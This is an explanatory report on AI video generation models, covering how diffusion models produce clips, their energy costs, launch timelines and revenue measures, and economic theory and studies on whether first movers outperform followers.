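# Being first to market with AI video generation models: commercial results and effects on safety

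## What video generation models are, who released them and when

A video generation model is an AI model that produces video clips from a typed description (the prompt), images or other video. Meta and Google published examples in autumn 2022, and the New York start-up Runway began to offer such models to customers in 2023. By late 2026, more than a dozen developers, most of them in the United States and China, had products on the market. Over that time, clips grew from three or four seconds without sound to thirty seconds with sound.

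The buyers include advertisers, film studios and makers of short dramas for phones. In *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化* (2026), a report on 新华网, the website of China's state news agency Xinhua, industry executive Cai Yiming put the cost of an AI-made short drama at 30,000 to 50,000 yuan, compared with 300,000 to 500,000 yuan for a conventional shoot.

### How a model makes a clip

Nearly all current models work by diffusion. In training, developers add random noise to real clips and adjust a neural network until it can predict the clean clip from the noisy one. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually over several dozen steps, using the prompt to guide each step. *Video Diffusion Models* (2022) reported the first results of this method on video, with only modest changes to the method already used for still images.

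The early systems were chains of separate models. In Google Research's *Imagen Video*, the first model produced 16 frames of 40 by 24 pixels. Further models then added frames and increased the resolution to produce 128 frames of 1280 by 768 pixels, or 5.3 seconds of high-definition video.

Many later developers use a diffusion transformer, the design OpenAI described when it previewed its model Sora in February 2024. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes a network that compresses video in both space and time. The system then cuts the compressed video into "spacetime patches", small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a few moments and are used like words in a language model. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, processes all the noisy patches together and predicts clean ones, which a decoder turns back into pixels. The prediction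 for each patch can use information from every other patch, so a face in the first second can affect how the same face looks in the last. Sora could generate up to a minute of video in wide or tall formats, but OpenAI withheld the details of the model.

### Why a clip costs so much

Comparing every patch with every other is also what makes video expensive. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, worked out the arithmetic for WAN2.1, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and then checked it on an Nvidia H100 chip. For a clip of T frames, each H by W pixels, the number of patches, or tokens, is

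(1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16).

A clip of 81 frames at 720 by 1280 pixels, which lasts a little over five seconds, comes to about 76,500 tokens, or nearly six billion pairs of tokens. The smaller version of WAN2.1 has 32 layers and takes 50 steps, running twice at each step (with the prompt and without it), so it processes those pairs 3,200 times for one clip. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a clip twice as long needs about four times the computation. Doubling both height and width multiplies the computation by about sixteen, while doubling the number of steps doubles it.

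One such clip took almost seven minutes and about 90 watt-hours to generate on the chip. Delavande and colleagues compared this with 0.047 watt-hours for a piece of generated text, a ratio of roughly 2,000. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the text figure comes from a 2024 study that predates the long reasoning many chatbots now do before they answer, and the video code lacked some known speed-ups. Consumption also ranged from 0.14 to 415 watt-hours across the seven open models compared, whose clips differed in length and resolution. Commercial models could fall almost anywhere in that range. Generating video uses far more energy than generating ordinary text, but how many times more depends on the model and the clip.

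Prices have fallen. The Chinese developer Shengshu launched Vidu Q4 Preview in October 2026 at prices from 0.09 yuan a second, a little over one US cent, according to *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. But users rarely keep their first attempt. In DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November 2026 comparison of four models, the reviewer complained of spending 100 yuan on a handful of test clips. Developers pay for every clip that free users make, so they can lose a lot of money if they have a large audience.

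### Launch dates

A model may go through several public stages, which the table lists separately because news reports often call any of them a "release". A preview shows a model's output before the public can use the model. During limited access, only chosen testers or people from a waiting list can use it. General availability begins when any customer in the launch countries can use the product. A dash marks a stage that the developer skipped or never reached, or that has no clear public date.

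| Model (developer) | Research paper | Preview | Limited access | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make-A-Video (Meta) | September 2022 | 29 September 2022 | — | — |
| Imagen Video (Google) | October 2022 | 5 October 2022 | — | — |
| Gen-1 (Runway) | February 2023 | February 2023 | 8 February 2023 | By 5 May 2023 |
| Gen-2 (Runway) | — | 20 March 2023 | 20 March 2023 | By 6 June 2023 |
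| Pika (Pika Labs) | — | — | 2023, on Discord | December 2023 |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | November 2023 | — | November 2023, for research use | December 2023, for software developers |
| Sora (OpenAI) | February 2024, without model details | 15 February 2024 | February 2024 | December 2024 |
| Vidu (Shengshu) | May 2024 | April 2024 | — | July 2024 |
| Veo (Google) | — | May 2024 | May 2024 | April 2025, as Veo 2 |
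| Kling (Kuaishou) | — | — | June 2024 | July 2024 |
| Dream Machine (Luma Labs) | — | — | — | 12 June 2024 |
| Hailuo (MiniMax) | — | — | — | September 2024 |
| Seedance 1.0 (ByteDance) | June 2025 | — | — | June 2025 |
| Grok Imagine (xAI) | — | — | — | August 2025 |
| **Recent versions** | | | | |
| Gen-4.5 (Runway) | — | — | — | December 2025 |
| Aleph 2.0, for editing (Runway) | — | — | — | 21 May 2026 |
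| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | — | — | — | 31 July 2026 |
| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | — | — | 28 September 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Vidu Q4 Preview (Shengshu) | — | — | — | 8 October 2026 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | — | — | — | 5 November 2026 |

Who came first depends on whether one counts research announcements, public code or products. Meta was the first large company to publish, announcing its system in *Introducing Make-A-Video* (Meta AI, 2022) alongside the research paper *Make-A-Video* (Singer, Polyak and colleagues, 2022). Google followed within a week (SiliconANGLE, *Google follows Meta in introducing text-to-video AI*, 2022). Neither model became a product. Meta mentioned only a planned demo, and Google withheld its model over concerns about misuse and training data. Earlier in 2022, a Chinese research group had released the code for another model, CogVideo, on GitHub, which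 helped researchers but was not a product for ordinary customers.

Runway was the first to sell a video generation model. Its Gen-1 restyles existing footage (Esser, Chiu and colleagues, *Structure and Content-Guided Video Synthesis with Diffusion Models*, 2023), and Gen-2 added clips made from text alone. Gen-2 had a waiting list on the chat platform Discord in March 2023, and by 6 June anyone could use it in a browser or an iPhone app (The Decoder, 2023). Axios' *Runway brings AI movie-making to the masses* (2023) relayed Runway's description of Gen-2 as the first publicly available text-to-video product and noted that Meta and Google had released no public tools. ETCentric's *Runway Makes Next Advance in Consumer Text-to-Video AI* (2023) more cautiously wrote of "an early entry". That caution is fair, because whether Runway was first depends on how the product is defined, and the London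 company Synthesia had sold videos with AI presenters since 2019. A first mover, or pioneer, usually means the first developer to sell or openly offer a new kind of product, rather than only demonstrate it, and Runway fits that meaning for models that generate whole scenes.

OpenAI has a different claim to being first, since Sora's preview was the first to show realistic clips of up to a minute. Google's research system Phenaki had already produced a video of about two minutes in 2022. But The Decoder reported that Jonathan Ho, Imagen Video's lead author, said at the time that the next step was to combine Phenaki's length with Imagen Video's image quality. Sora's preview publicly showed something close to that combination.

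OpenAI's customers could not use Sora until almost ten months after the preview. Dream Machine, Kling, Vidu and Hailuo all opened in the meantime. OpenAI was therefore a pioneer by date of preview but a follower by date of sale, so Sora's closure in 2026 can be seen as the failure of either an early leader or a latecomer, depending on which date is used. Below, "first mover" and "follower" refer to dates of sale or open offer unless the text specifies a preview.

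Later entrants have also been first with some features, and the product has changed. Veo 3 made synchronised dialogue and sound effects a selling point in May 2025. By July 2026, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), a user of Seedance 2.5 could supply 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references for a single 30-second clip. A lead in three-second silent clips may be worth little in that market. Runway has moved part of its effort to "world models", which generate a scene that the user can steer as it runs. The newest entry in its *Research Papers*, from September 2026, is a model of this kind.

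### What counts as success

Revenue is an imperfect measure of a video model's commercial results. Private companies seldom publish it in full, and it leaves out costs, which are high for video. It can also include money earned from other developers' models. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* lists tools from Kling, MiniMax and other developers among the additions of November 2026. Runway is therefore partly an aggregator, a service that sells access to several developers' models through one interface, and some of its subscribers may be paying mainly for a rival's model.

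Young companies more often quote annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription and contract revenue expressed as a yearly rate. A customer who pays $20 a month adds $240 to ARR on the first day, whether or not they stay for a second month. For example, 新华网 reported that Kling's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was above 650 million yuan and its ARR in March was close to $500 million. Four quarters at 650 million yuan would total 2.6 billion yuan, somewhat under $400 million. Both reported figures can be right, because sales were rising and ARR is based on the pace of sales at the end of the quarter. ARR is a poor guide to a year's income when growth may stop.

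A run rate is an even looser measure, because it scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. It includes one-off purchases, such as the credits for clips that many video services sell alongside subscriptions. Companies do not always distinguish the two terms. In the same report, the head of Kunlun, a Chinese company with short-drama platforms, gave monthly gross receipts of more than $48 million and an "ARR" of more than $570 million. Twelve times $48 million is $576 million, so the "ARR" appears to be a run rate based on one month's gross receipts.

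User counts are larger but less informative. Kling reported 100 million users in June 2026, and Runway's home page, *Building Real-World Intelligence*, lists "60m+ creatives". Neither number separates people who pay, or who came back last month, from those who tried the product once. 钛媒体's *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元* puts Runway's ARR at just over $200 million, which is three or four dollars per user per year, so most of those users are very unlikely to be paying subscribers.

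Retention, the share of users who return after a set time, would help fill this gap. Developers rarely publish it, and Xinhuanet listed low consumer retention as an industry-wide problem. Retention may still mislead if the returning users are on free plans, or if a studio with a large budget needs the product for only two months a year.

Market share is one company's portion of all sales or use, so it depends on what is counted. General-purpose AI models have started to make it less clear which products belong in the market. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes people making promotional videos with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which writes code for the animation instead of generating footage. A count of video models alone would miss those customers. A share of clips would also differ from a share of revenue, since a cheap or free service can produce many clips and earn little.

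The last measure is survival, meaning whether customers can still use the product. It is easy to check but very coarse, because a rich parent company can keep a loss-making service open for years, and a developer can close a popular one to free its chips for other work. Closure is also not always final. In November 2026, DoNews reported signs that OpenAI might restart Sora.

Since 2023, have the developers that entered the market early done better commercially than those that followed? And did the presence of rivals affect when companies released their models and what safeguards those models had at release?

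## Economic theory on why entering first can help or hurt

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants usually advised companies to enter a new market first. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* traces much of the later doubt about this advice to two scholars, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery. In *First Movers Advantages*, Montgomery and Lieberman (1988) reviewed the existing research and named three sources of advantage: technological leadership, the chance to take scarce assets before anyone else, and customers' reluctance to leave a product they know. Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, in *Entry Timing Advantages*, later called this the most widely accepted classification.

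Followers have advantages too. They can free-ride on the pioneer's spending and enter once it is clearer what works and what people want. A shift in technology or demand can let them enter the market, and the pioneer may be too committed to its existing approach to respond.

*First mover advantage*, an encyclopedia entry that Lieberman later wrote for a 2010 edition, argues that a pioneer's lead will last only if the market offers at least one of four things: technology the pioneer can keep to itself, resources it can take first, switching costs, or network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

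### Technology and feedback data

A pioneer with better technology keeps its lead only while rivals cannot copy that technology. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025), which analyzes competition among generative AI firms and deals mostly with language models, argues that patents are little help in AI. Google researchers published the transformer openly in 2017, and much AI research is too abstract to patent. Developers rely more on secrecy. They can withhold a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), details of their training data and the craft knowledge engineers gain by trial and error.

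Secrecy may only delay rivals. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's language model Llama leaked a week after Meta began taking requests for access. By the end of that year, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced were built on Llama or one of two models derived from it. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that neither patents nor secrecy will keep capable rivals out for good, though they think pioneers can keep a good deal to themselves in the meantime.

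Followers in AI video could learn from published work, including Google's and Runway's papers and the open model WAN2.1. For technological leadership to last, a pioneer's unpublished knowledge, such as how to select footage or generate clips cheaply, would have to matter more than what was published, and the people who had that knowledge would have to stay. Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, cite surveys in which learning and lead time typically protected firms better than patents did, but they add that a pioneer that hires the best staff first will find it hard to keep them.

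A head start may also lead rivals to give up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions even a tiny lead can have this effect. The result depends on whether the firm behind can leapfrog the leader. A developer can train a new video model from scratch and go straight past the current best, so a lead of a few months probably deters very few companies that can afford the training.

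Feedback from users could be harder to copy. Azoulay and colleagues describe a loop in which people use a model, their corrections improve it, and the improved model attracts more people. For video, the useful signals would be which clips people download, which they regenerate, and how they change their prompts. This feedback would give an early entrant a lasting lead only if paid raters could not supply equally good judgments and if feedback on one model still helped to train the next.

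Old feedback probably does not keep its value. A developer can learn little about dialogue, or about how a thirty-second scene should hold together, from choices between silent four-second clips. Lieberman and Montgomery warned more generally that early entrants may acquire the "wrong" resources, which lose their value as the market changes. Azoulay and colleagues thought it too early to say whether human feedback would favour large firms, because training on it involves a trade-off with the variety of a model's output. Less variety would be a drawback in a tool for creative work.

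### Chips, licences and customers who stay

Lieberman thinks that taking scarce assets first seldom brings a large advantage in practice. With computing power, for example, a pioneer could shut out rivals only if chips were in short supply and it had already reserved them under long contracts. Few start-ups could do that against the largest buyers. Azoulay and colleagues cite Meta's plan to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices.

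Licences to train on film and television footage might protect a pioneer better, but only if they were exclusive, ran for years and covered footage that rivals could not replace. Copyright law affects whether rivals could replace it, and Azoulay and colleagues described that law as unsettled. If courts required developers to license their training data, these licences would be worth more, but the richest developers would tend to get them, whether or not they had entered first.

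Customers face switching costs when they have invested in adapting to a product, learned skills that apply only to it, or signed a contract that makes leaving expensive. A studio that uses a video model has project files, saved characters and staff who know which prompts work, but much of this is easy to move to another model. A finished clip is an ordinary video file, and anyone can paste a prompt into another model. Lock-in requires something the studio can't move, such as a character whose face only one model reproduces reliably. Staff training also does less to keep customers if the controls change with every version.

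Aggregators reduce switching costs further, since a customer can try a rival's model without opening a new account. But they may also shift lock-in from the model to the interface. A studio whose projects and habits are tied to Runway's interface is more likely to stay with Runway, even when it uses Kling's model to make the clips.

Data on language models give some idea of how loyal customers are. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied purchases through OpenRouter, an aggregator for language models. New models gained users quickly and levelled off within weeks, and apps commonly used several models at once. But aggregators make switching easy, so people who choose to buy through one may be less loyal than most. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and found that most firms concentrated their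 use on a single model. The share of firms using several had risen, which the researchers took as a sign of experimentation. The leading models still changed frequently, so customers can use mainly one model at a time without staying with it for long.

A well-known brand should help most where buyers cannot judge quality before they pay. Anyone can judge a clip by watching it, so a brand probably matters more for what a test clip does not reveal, such as whether the service will still exist next year or whether the footage will lead to a copyright claim.

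Network effects look weak for a plain video generator, because people can watch a clip without the tool that made it. They would be stronger if users shared templates and characters that worked in only one product, or if the product were a social network. Being first with such a platform is also riskier, according to UCLA Anderson Review, because it is hard to predict what people will want from a new kind of platform and hard to change it afterwards.

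### What followers gain

A pioneer spends money to find out what works. Products in many industries converge on one format, which economists call the dominant design, and Lieberman points out that a follower who enters at that point avoids the failed experiments. A company that started work on video in 2024 could skip the early chains of models and go straight to the diffusion transformer, because OpenAI had already spent the money to show, with Sora's preview, that the design worked.

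Followers also spend less on persuading customers. The first company to sell generated video has to explain its uses to advertisers and film studios, while later ones can watch which of those customers keep paying. Customers may then start to want features the pioneer did not prepare for, as they did when developers began to offer dialogue and sound effects. A pioneer with paying customers has some reason to respond slowly, since studios dislike changes halfway through a project and its engineers have built their skills around the existing system. Runway got around this by selling rivals' models alongside its own, though it presumably has to share the revenue.

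Lieberman and Montgomery argued that pioneering suits firms that are good at developing new products, and that firms stronger in marketing and manufacturing may do better to wait. Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that giants should probably aim to be fast followers, while a small start-up's only good option is to pioneer a market or at least a niche. Runway and Google roughly fit those roles in video, though worries about misuse also contributed to Google's late entry. Pioneers and followers may therefore differ in size, skill and caution before either sells anything, which makes it hard to attribute their later results to when they entered.

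### Complementary assets

Innovators often fail to profit from their inventions while imitators and customers benefit. *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) attributes this largely to a lack of complementary assets, which are the other things a firm needs to profit from an invention, such as factories, distribution or a trusted name. Where imitation is easy, the profits may go to whoever owns those assets, and an innovator without them may fail even with the best product.

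The assets have to be hard to obtain. Azoulay and colleagues distinguish generic assets, which anyone can buy, from specialised assets, which are tailored to the innovation and have few substitutes. They name six that matter for generative AI: the computing environment for training, the capacity to serve users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and the feedback loop from users.

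Capacity to serve users should matter especially in video because each clip is expensive to generate. Distribution also matters, because a company that owns a video platform, as several developers do, can offer its generator to people who already post there. This advantage would be greatest if the platform favored its own tool. If the platform accepts uploads from every tool, rivals' customers can show their work there too.

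Safety procedures are a less obvious advantage. Azoulay and colleagues reason that developers who have already invested in testing and complaint handling will find it easier to satisfy regulators and win trust. Strict rules could then strengthen the leaders, much as European privacy law increased concentration among web service providers. For a video developer, the equivalent would be reliable filters and provenance marking, meaning watermarks or metadata that identify a clip as AI-generated. Building these safeguards takes time before a launch, but they may win business from film studios or advertisers that fear legal trouble.

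Azoulay and colleagues therefore predicted a concentrated market in which large incumbents own the underlying models and newcomers mostly build products on top of them. They acknowledged that they could be wrong if cheaper training methods made computing power less decisive, if the most important asset was not yet visible, or if one "rogue" giant gave its models away to weaken the others.

Later evidence on language models is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source entrants drove rapid growth in the number of models and of companies making them, and that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same ability. A later version of the work, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, estimated that the price of a given level of ability had fallen roughly a thousandfold. These findings suggest that incumbents have not managed to keep competitors out of the market.

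Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* cites an estimate by Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser, that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the revenue. Lower prices explain most of the gap. If open models did a third of the work at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would bring in about 5% of the revenue. In video too, a developer that gives its model away or sells it very cheaply would push down what a pioneer can charge.

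### How fast the market and the technology move

In *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, Suarez and Lanzolla (2007) developed an argument they had made in Harvard Business Review in 2005. They argued that whether a lead lasts depends on how fast the market grows and how fast the technology changes. A single firm can rarely control either. Zawya's *First mover truths* (2005) gives examples of the possible combinations.

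Pioneers do best when the market and the technology both change slowly. William Henry Hoover produced the first commercial upright vacuum cleaner of its type in 1908, and by 1930 fewer than 5% of households had bought one. The company had time to reach each new group of customers, while rivals had few chances to overtake it with better technology. Where the market grows quickly but the technology is mature, a strong company can still keep its lead. Sony had close to 48% of the personal-stereo market ten years after it launched the Walkman, thanks to its design, marketing and brand.

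Fast technical change makes things harder for the pioneer. If demand is slow to follow, the pioneer loses money for years while improved rivals keep arriving, and it needs a great deal of money to survive. If demand also grows quickly, the pioneer often lacks the capacity to serve it, which leaves many customers for newcomers. Netscape's web browser produced large gains for shareholders before Microsoft overtook it.

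In video, both the technology and the market have changed fast since 2023, so the theory suggests that early leads should be short and that being able to serve a large audience should matter more than starting early. But an industry's pace is much easier to judge in hindsight. If progress in video slowed, the developer then in front might gain something like Hoover's lasting lead, whether or not it launched first in 2023.

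### A hypothetical choice of entry date

A firm that waits to adopt a new technology gives up profit but may pay less to adopt it, a trade-off Reinganum (1981) described in *On the diffusion of new technology*. A developer deciding when to launch a video model faces the same trade-off.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is planning for the next 36 months. It can train a model now for $60 million, or wait a year and train a better one for $20 million. In either case, a rival enters the market after *d* months, where *d* is at most 12. If the developer enters now, it earns $10 million a month after running costs until the rival arrives, and $2 million a month from then on. If it waits, its better model earns $4 million a month for the remaining 24 months.

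In millions of dollars, the profit over the whole period is:

- Enter now: −60 + 10*d* + 2 × (36 − *d*) = 12 + 8*d*
- Wait a year: −20 + 4 × 24 = 76

The two are equal when *d* is 8, so the developer should enter now if its lead is longer than that and wait if it is shorter.

Real developers can also enter now and replace the model later. Suppose that after a year, the developer in this example spends another $20 million on the better model, which then earns $4 million a month. The developer's total profit becomes 40 + 8*d*, and the more profitable choice changes at four and a half months.

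| Months alone in the market | Enter now, keep the model | Enter now, retrain after a year | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $36m | $64m | $76m |
| 6 | $60m | $88m | $76m |
| 8 | $76m | $104m | $76m |
| 12 | $108m | $136m | $76m |

The break-even lead depends heavily on how much the early model earns after the lead ends. If switching costs kept its income at $3 million a month instead of $2 million, a four-month lead would be enough without retraining. At $1 million a month, the developer would need a lead of just over eleven months. At $4 million, it should enter now even if it would have no lead. Discounting future income and costs by 1% a month matters much less, shortening the original break-even lead from eight months to about seven and a half.

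### Racing and waiting

The example treats the rival's launch date as fixed, but the rival also chooses when to launch. With a lead of twelve months, entering now and keeping the model is worth $32 million more than waiting. A rival facing the same payoff would have reason to launch slightly earlier, even if training cost more at that date, and the first developer would then have reason to launch earlier still. Economists call this a pre-emption game. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms, the threat of being beaten pushes adoption earlier until the leader earns no more than the follower. If the gain from going first is small enough, however, both firms can wait and adopt late at the same time.

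In a waiting game, by contrast, each firm would rather let the other go first. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late Than Early*, built a model in which either game can arise. Two firms share a technology whose quality, *x*, improves at a steady rate, and each can release one product. The first earns a monopoly profit *R*(*x*) until the other arrives. After that, each firm's profit *r* depends on how far its quality is ahead of or behind its rival's. Write δ for the discount rate and θ for the quality gap at which the follower does best to enter. If the first product comes out at quality *x*, the values of leading and following are

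Leader: *L*(*x*) = e^(−δ*x*) × [(1 − e^(−δθ)) × *R*(*x*) + e^(−δθ) × *r*(−θ)]

Follower: *F*(*x*) = e^(−δ*x*) × e^(−δθ) × *r*(θ)

The term with *R*(*x*) is the leader's income while it is the only seller, and the term with *r*(−θ) is its income when it sells the worse product. When quality is low, a monopoly is worth little and following can pay more. As quality rises, leading becomes more attractive relative to following, until the two are worth the same.

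If that point comes before the leader's best moment to enter, the firms race, and one enters too early to get the most from its lead. If it comes later, one firm enters at its own best moment, while the other keeps improving the technology and earns more than the leader. In an example with customers who differ in how much they value quality, Dutta and colleagues found that this second outcome occurs only if those differences are large enough. Video customers do differ in this way, since a film studio may pay heavily for a better picture that someone making a joke for friends would hardly notice. Strong lock-in or slow imitation would make a race more likely.

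The model also implies that an established company may have to enter before a newcomer, contrary to Lieberman's advice to giants. A firm that already sells an older product loses some of those sales when it launches the new one, so its best date for entering first is later than a newcomer's. If the newcomer lets its own best date pass, it shows that it intends to follow, and the established firm has to go first. For example, a seller of stock footage or editing software might launch a mediocre video generator while a start-up works on a better one.

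Both accounts leave out important features of the video market. Dutta and colleagues allow each firm a single release, whereas video developers often release new versions and can repair a weak start, as the table's retraining column illustrates. The market also has far more than two developers, and Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) showed in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* that entry dates can bunch together when there are more than two firms. Dream Machine, Kling, Vidu and Hailuo fit that pattern, since all four opened to the public between June and September 2024, but a technical advance that reached every developer at about the same time could produce the same bunching.

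Developers may also have different incentives for previewing a model than for selling it. A preview costs little compared with serving millions of users, and the first impressive one gets most of the attention, so developers have reason to race. They have more reason to delay a public launch when every clip costs money to generate and next year's model will be better and cheaper to run. A developer with both incentives might well preview a model early and sell it late, as OpenAI did with Sora, although a shortage of chips or unfinished safety work would lead to the same delay.

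## Statistical studies of pioneers in other markets

Theory gives reasons to expect both lasting leads and early exits, so we need data to tell which is more common. Marketing researchers began collecting it in the 1980s, mostly on ordinary products such as chewing gum, freeze-dried coffee and furniture polish. Early studies pointed to lasting leads, because pioneers still had much larger market shares than their followers decades after entering. Later researchers asked which firms those samples had left out, and whether the pioneers' large shares had been profitable.

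### Market share by order of entry

William Robinson and Claes Fornell published one of the best-known results in 1985, using PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database of managers' answers about their own business units. *First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets* (Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban, 1994) reports that among the 371 mature consumer-goods businesses in the 1985 study, the average market share was 29% for pioneers, 17% for early followers and 12% for late entrants. Over four in five of those pioneers had been selling in their market for at least 20 years. Robinson later found a similar pattern among 1,209 industrial businesses, with shares of 29%, 21% and 15%.

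Order of entry alone explained 18% of the variation in market share among the consumer businesses and 9% among the industrial ones, so most of the variation had other causes. When Robinson and Fornell also controlled for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors, the direct effect of pioneering turned negative, though it was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against pioneering than it looks, because an early start may help a firm build quality or pay for advertising, and a regression that holds those constant would remove that part of the advantage.

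Urban and colleagues (1986), in *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands*, used each brand's exact place in the order of entry. They fitted a model to 82 brands in 24 categories of consumer goods, then checked its predictions on 47 more brands in 12 other categories. For brands with equally good positioning (how well the product fits what buyers want) and equal advertising, the result comes close to a simple rule:

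share of the *n*th entrant ÷ share of the pioneer ≈ 1/√*n*

The square root of 2 is about 1.41, so the second brand's market share is about 71% of the pioneer's. The third brand's share is 1/1.73, or 58%, of the pioneer's, and the fourth's is half the pioneer's. Dividing each ratio by the sum of all the ratios gives the brand's market share. With four brands, the estimated ratios add up to 2.80, so the pioneer has 1/2.80 of the market, or about 36%.

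| Entrant | 1/√*n* | Estimated ratio to the pioneer | Share of a four-brand market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 35.7% |
| Second | 0.71 | 0.71 | 25.4% |
| Third | 0.58 | 0.58 | 20.8% |
| Fourth | 0.50 | 0.51 | 18.1% |

The gaps between brands were wider than the rule implies. With order of entry as the only variable, the model's exponent was −0.61 instead of roughly −0.5, which predicts that the fourth brand would have 43% of the pioneer's share. Later brands therefore also seem to have had weaker positioning or smaller advertising budgets.

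Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban (1995), in *Order of Market Entry*, presented the rule as established only for packaged consumer goods and prescription anti-ulcer drugs. The first and second brands in the original data had been on sale for more than 25 years on average. Anyone who applies the rule to a younger or faster-moving market assumes that its brands have had time to settle into a similar pattern.

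### Failed pioneers and survivorship bias

Both databases covered only businesses and brands that were still operating, which was a serious gap. They also relied on companies' own accounts of when they had entered the market. In PIMS, 52% of firms said yes when asked whether their business was "one of the pioneers", including direct competitors in the same category.

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) used accounts written while each market was forming. They traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through 450 articles and 125 books. The main results cover 36 categories, because the other 14, including soap and flour, were too old for them to identify the first seller.

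In 17 of the 36 categories, or 47%, the pioneer had stopped selling the product under its original brand. The average pioneer had 10% of the market in 1990, and four of the 36 still led. Among the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer had led for five years.

Golder and Tellis did not pick categories in which pioneers tended to do badly. Twelve of the categories came from a list of brands that had led their markets in 1923, and most of those brands still led in 1983. They chose seven more because the supposed pioneer was famous, as with Xerox and Polaroid.

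Survivorship bias, the error of studying only firms that lasted, accounts for about half of the gap between this 10% and the earlier figure of roughly 30%. The 19 surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%. The other 17 had none, so the average over all 36 is (19 × 19%) ÷ 36, or 10%. A survey of only the survivors would have nearly doubled the pioneers' apparent share, even if every answer were accurate.

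The rest of the gap probably arises because people misidentify the pioneer. Once a pioneer has disappeared, people inside and outside a successful follower may come to believe that the follower was first. In the 1960s, for instance, the business press described the restaurant chain Howard Johnson's in terms that would now make readers think of McDonald's.

Golder and Tellis also looked at early leaders, the firms with the largest share when each market began to grow quickly. On average, these firms entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after it in the postwar categories. Their average share was 28%, almost the same as that of the self-described pioneers in PIMS. This similarity supports Golder and Tellis's suspicion that surveys had recorded many early leaders as pioneers, although it could be a coincidence.

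Robinson and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier studies, objected to this way of identifying pioneers. Golder and Tellis named Trommer's Red Letter as the pioneer of light beer, but a small Brooklyn brewer had sold it for only about six weeks in 1961. Robinson and colleagues counted a firm as an entrant only if it reached a competitive scale, which made Miller Lite the pioneer in 1975. They also defined some markets more narrowly, for example by treating plain-paper copying as a separate market that Xerox had pioneered. Under their definitions, 12 of the 36 pioneers still led, rather than four.

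The objection has some force, because six weeks of local sales is a poor test of what early entry can achieve. But a scale requirement also excludes many of the weakest pioneers before their results are measured. Golder and Tellis had also warned that if categories are narrow enough, every leader is the pioneer of something. In AI video, a narrow category could make Google the pioneer of clips with synchronised sound. Even on the more generous count, two-thirds of the leaders had not been first.

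Only 8% of early leaders failed, compared with 47% of pioneers, but Golder and Tellis selected the early leaders because they had already succeeded. A follower that entered in the same year as an early leader and failed would have been left out. The difference therefore doesn't show that waiting is better. A fair comparison would need the failure rate of all followers. That rate also matters because leaving out failures exaggerates the pioneers' advantage only if pioneers fail more often than followers do.

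VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, pooled earlier statistical tests to see whether the choice of method affected the findings. They found little evidence that excluding failed firms made a difference, which seems to contradict Golder and Tellis. The two results may be consistent if followers failed about as often as pioneers. Excluding the failures would then raise both groups' average shares and could leave the pioneers ahead either way, but it would still make entering first look much safer than it was.

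Another remedy is to follow a market from its beginning, as *Order of Entry as a Moderator* (1996) did for four of its five product categories. This kept failed pioneers in the data for those four. The study still reported order-of-entry effects, which it explained by differences in how well marketing worked for early and late brands. Five categories are too few to show how common such effects are.

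### Profit and survival

VanderWerf and Mahon found that tests using market share were much more likely to find an advantage for first movers than tests using profit, survival or other measures of success. Tests that covered hand-picked industries or didn't account for each entrant's strength were also much more likely to find an advantage. Tests with none of these questionable features found one no more often than chance would produce.

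Market share as a measure favours pioneers, partly because the first seller starts with the whole market. A firm can also gain share through low prices or heavy spending. *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) found that pioneers in both consumer and industrial businesses had the usual demand-side benefits, but that their extra costs outweighed these benefits. On average, pioneers earned higher profits than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. Patents, a strong market position and customers who learned little about the alternatives all helped pioneers, and together could preserve their profit advantage.

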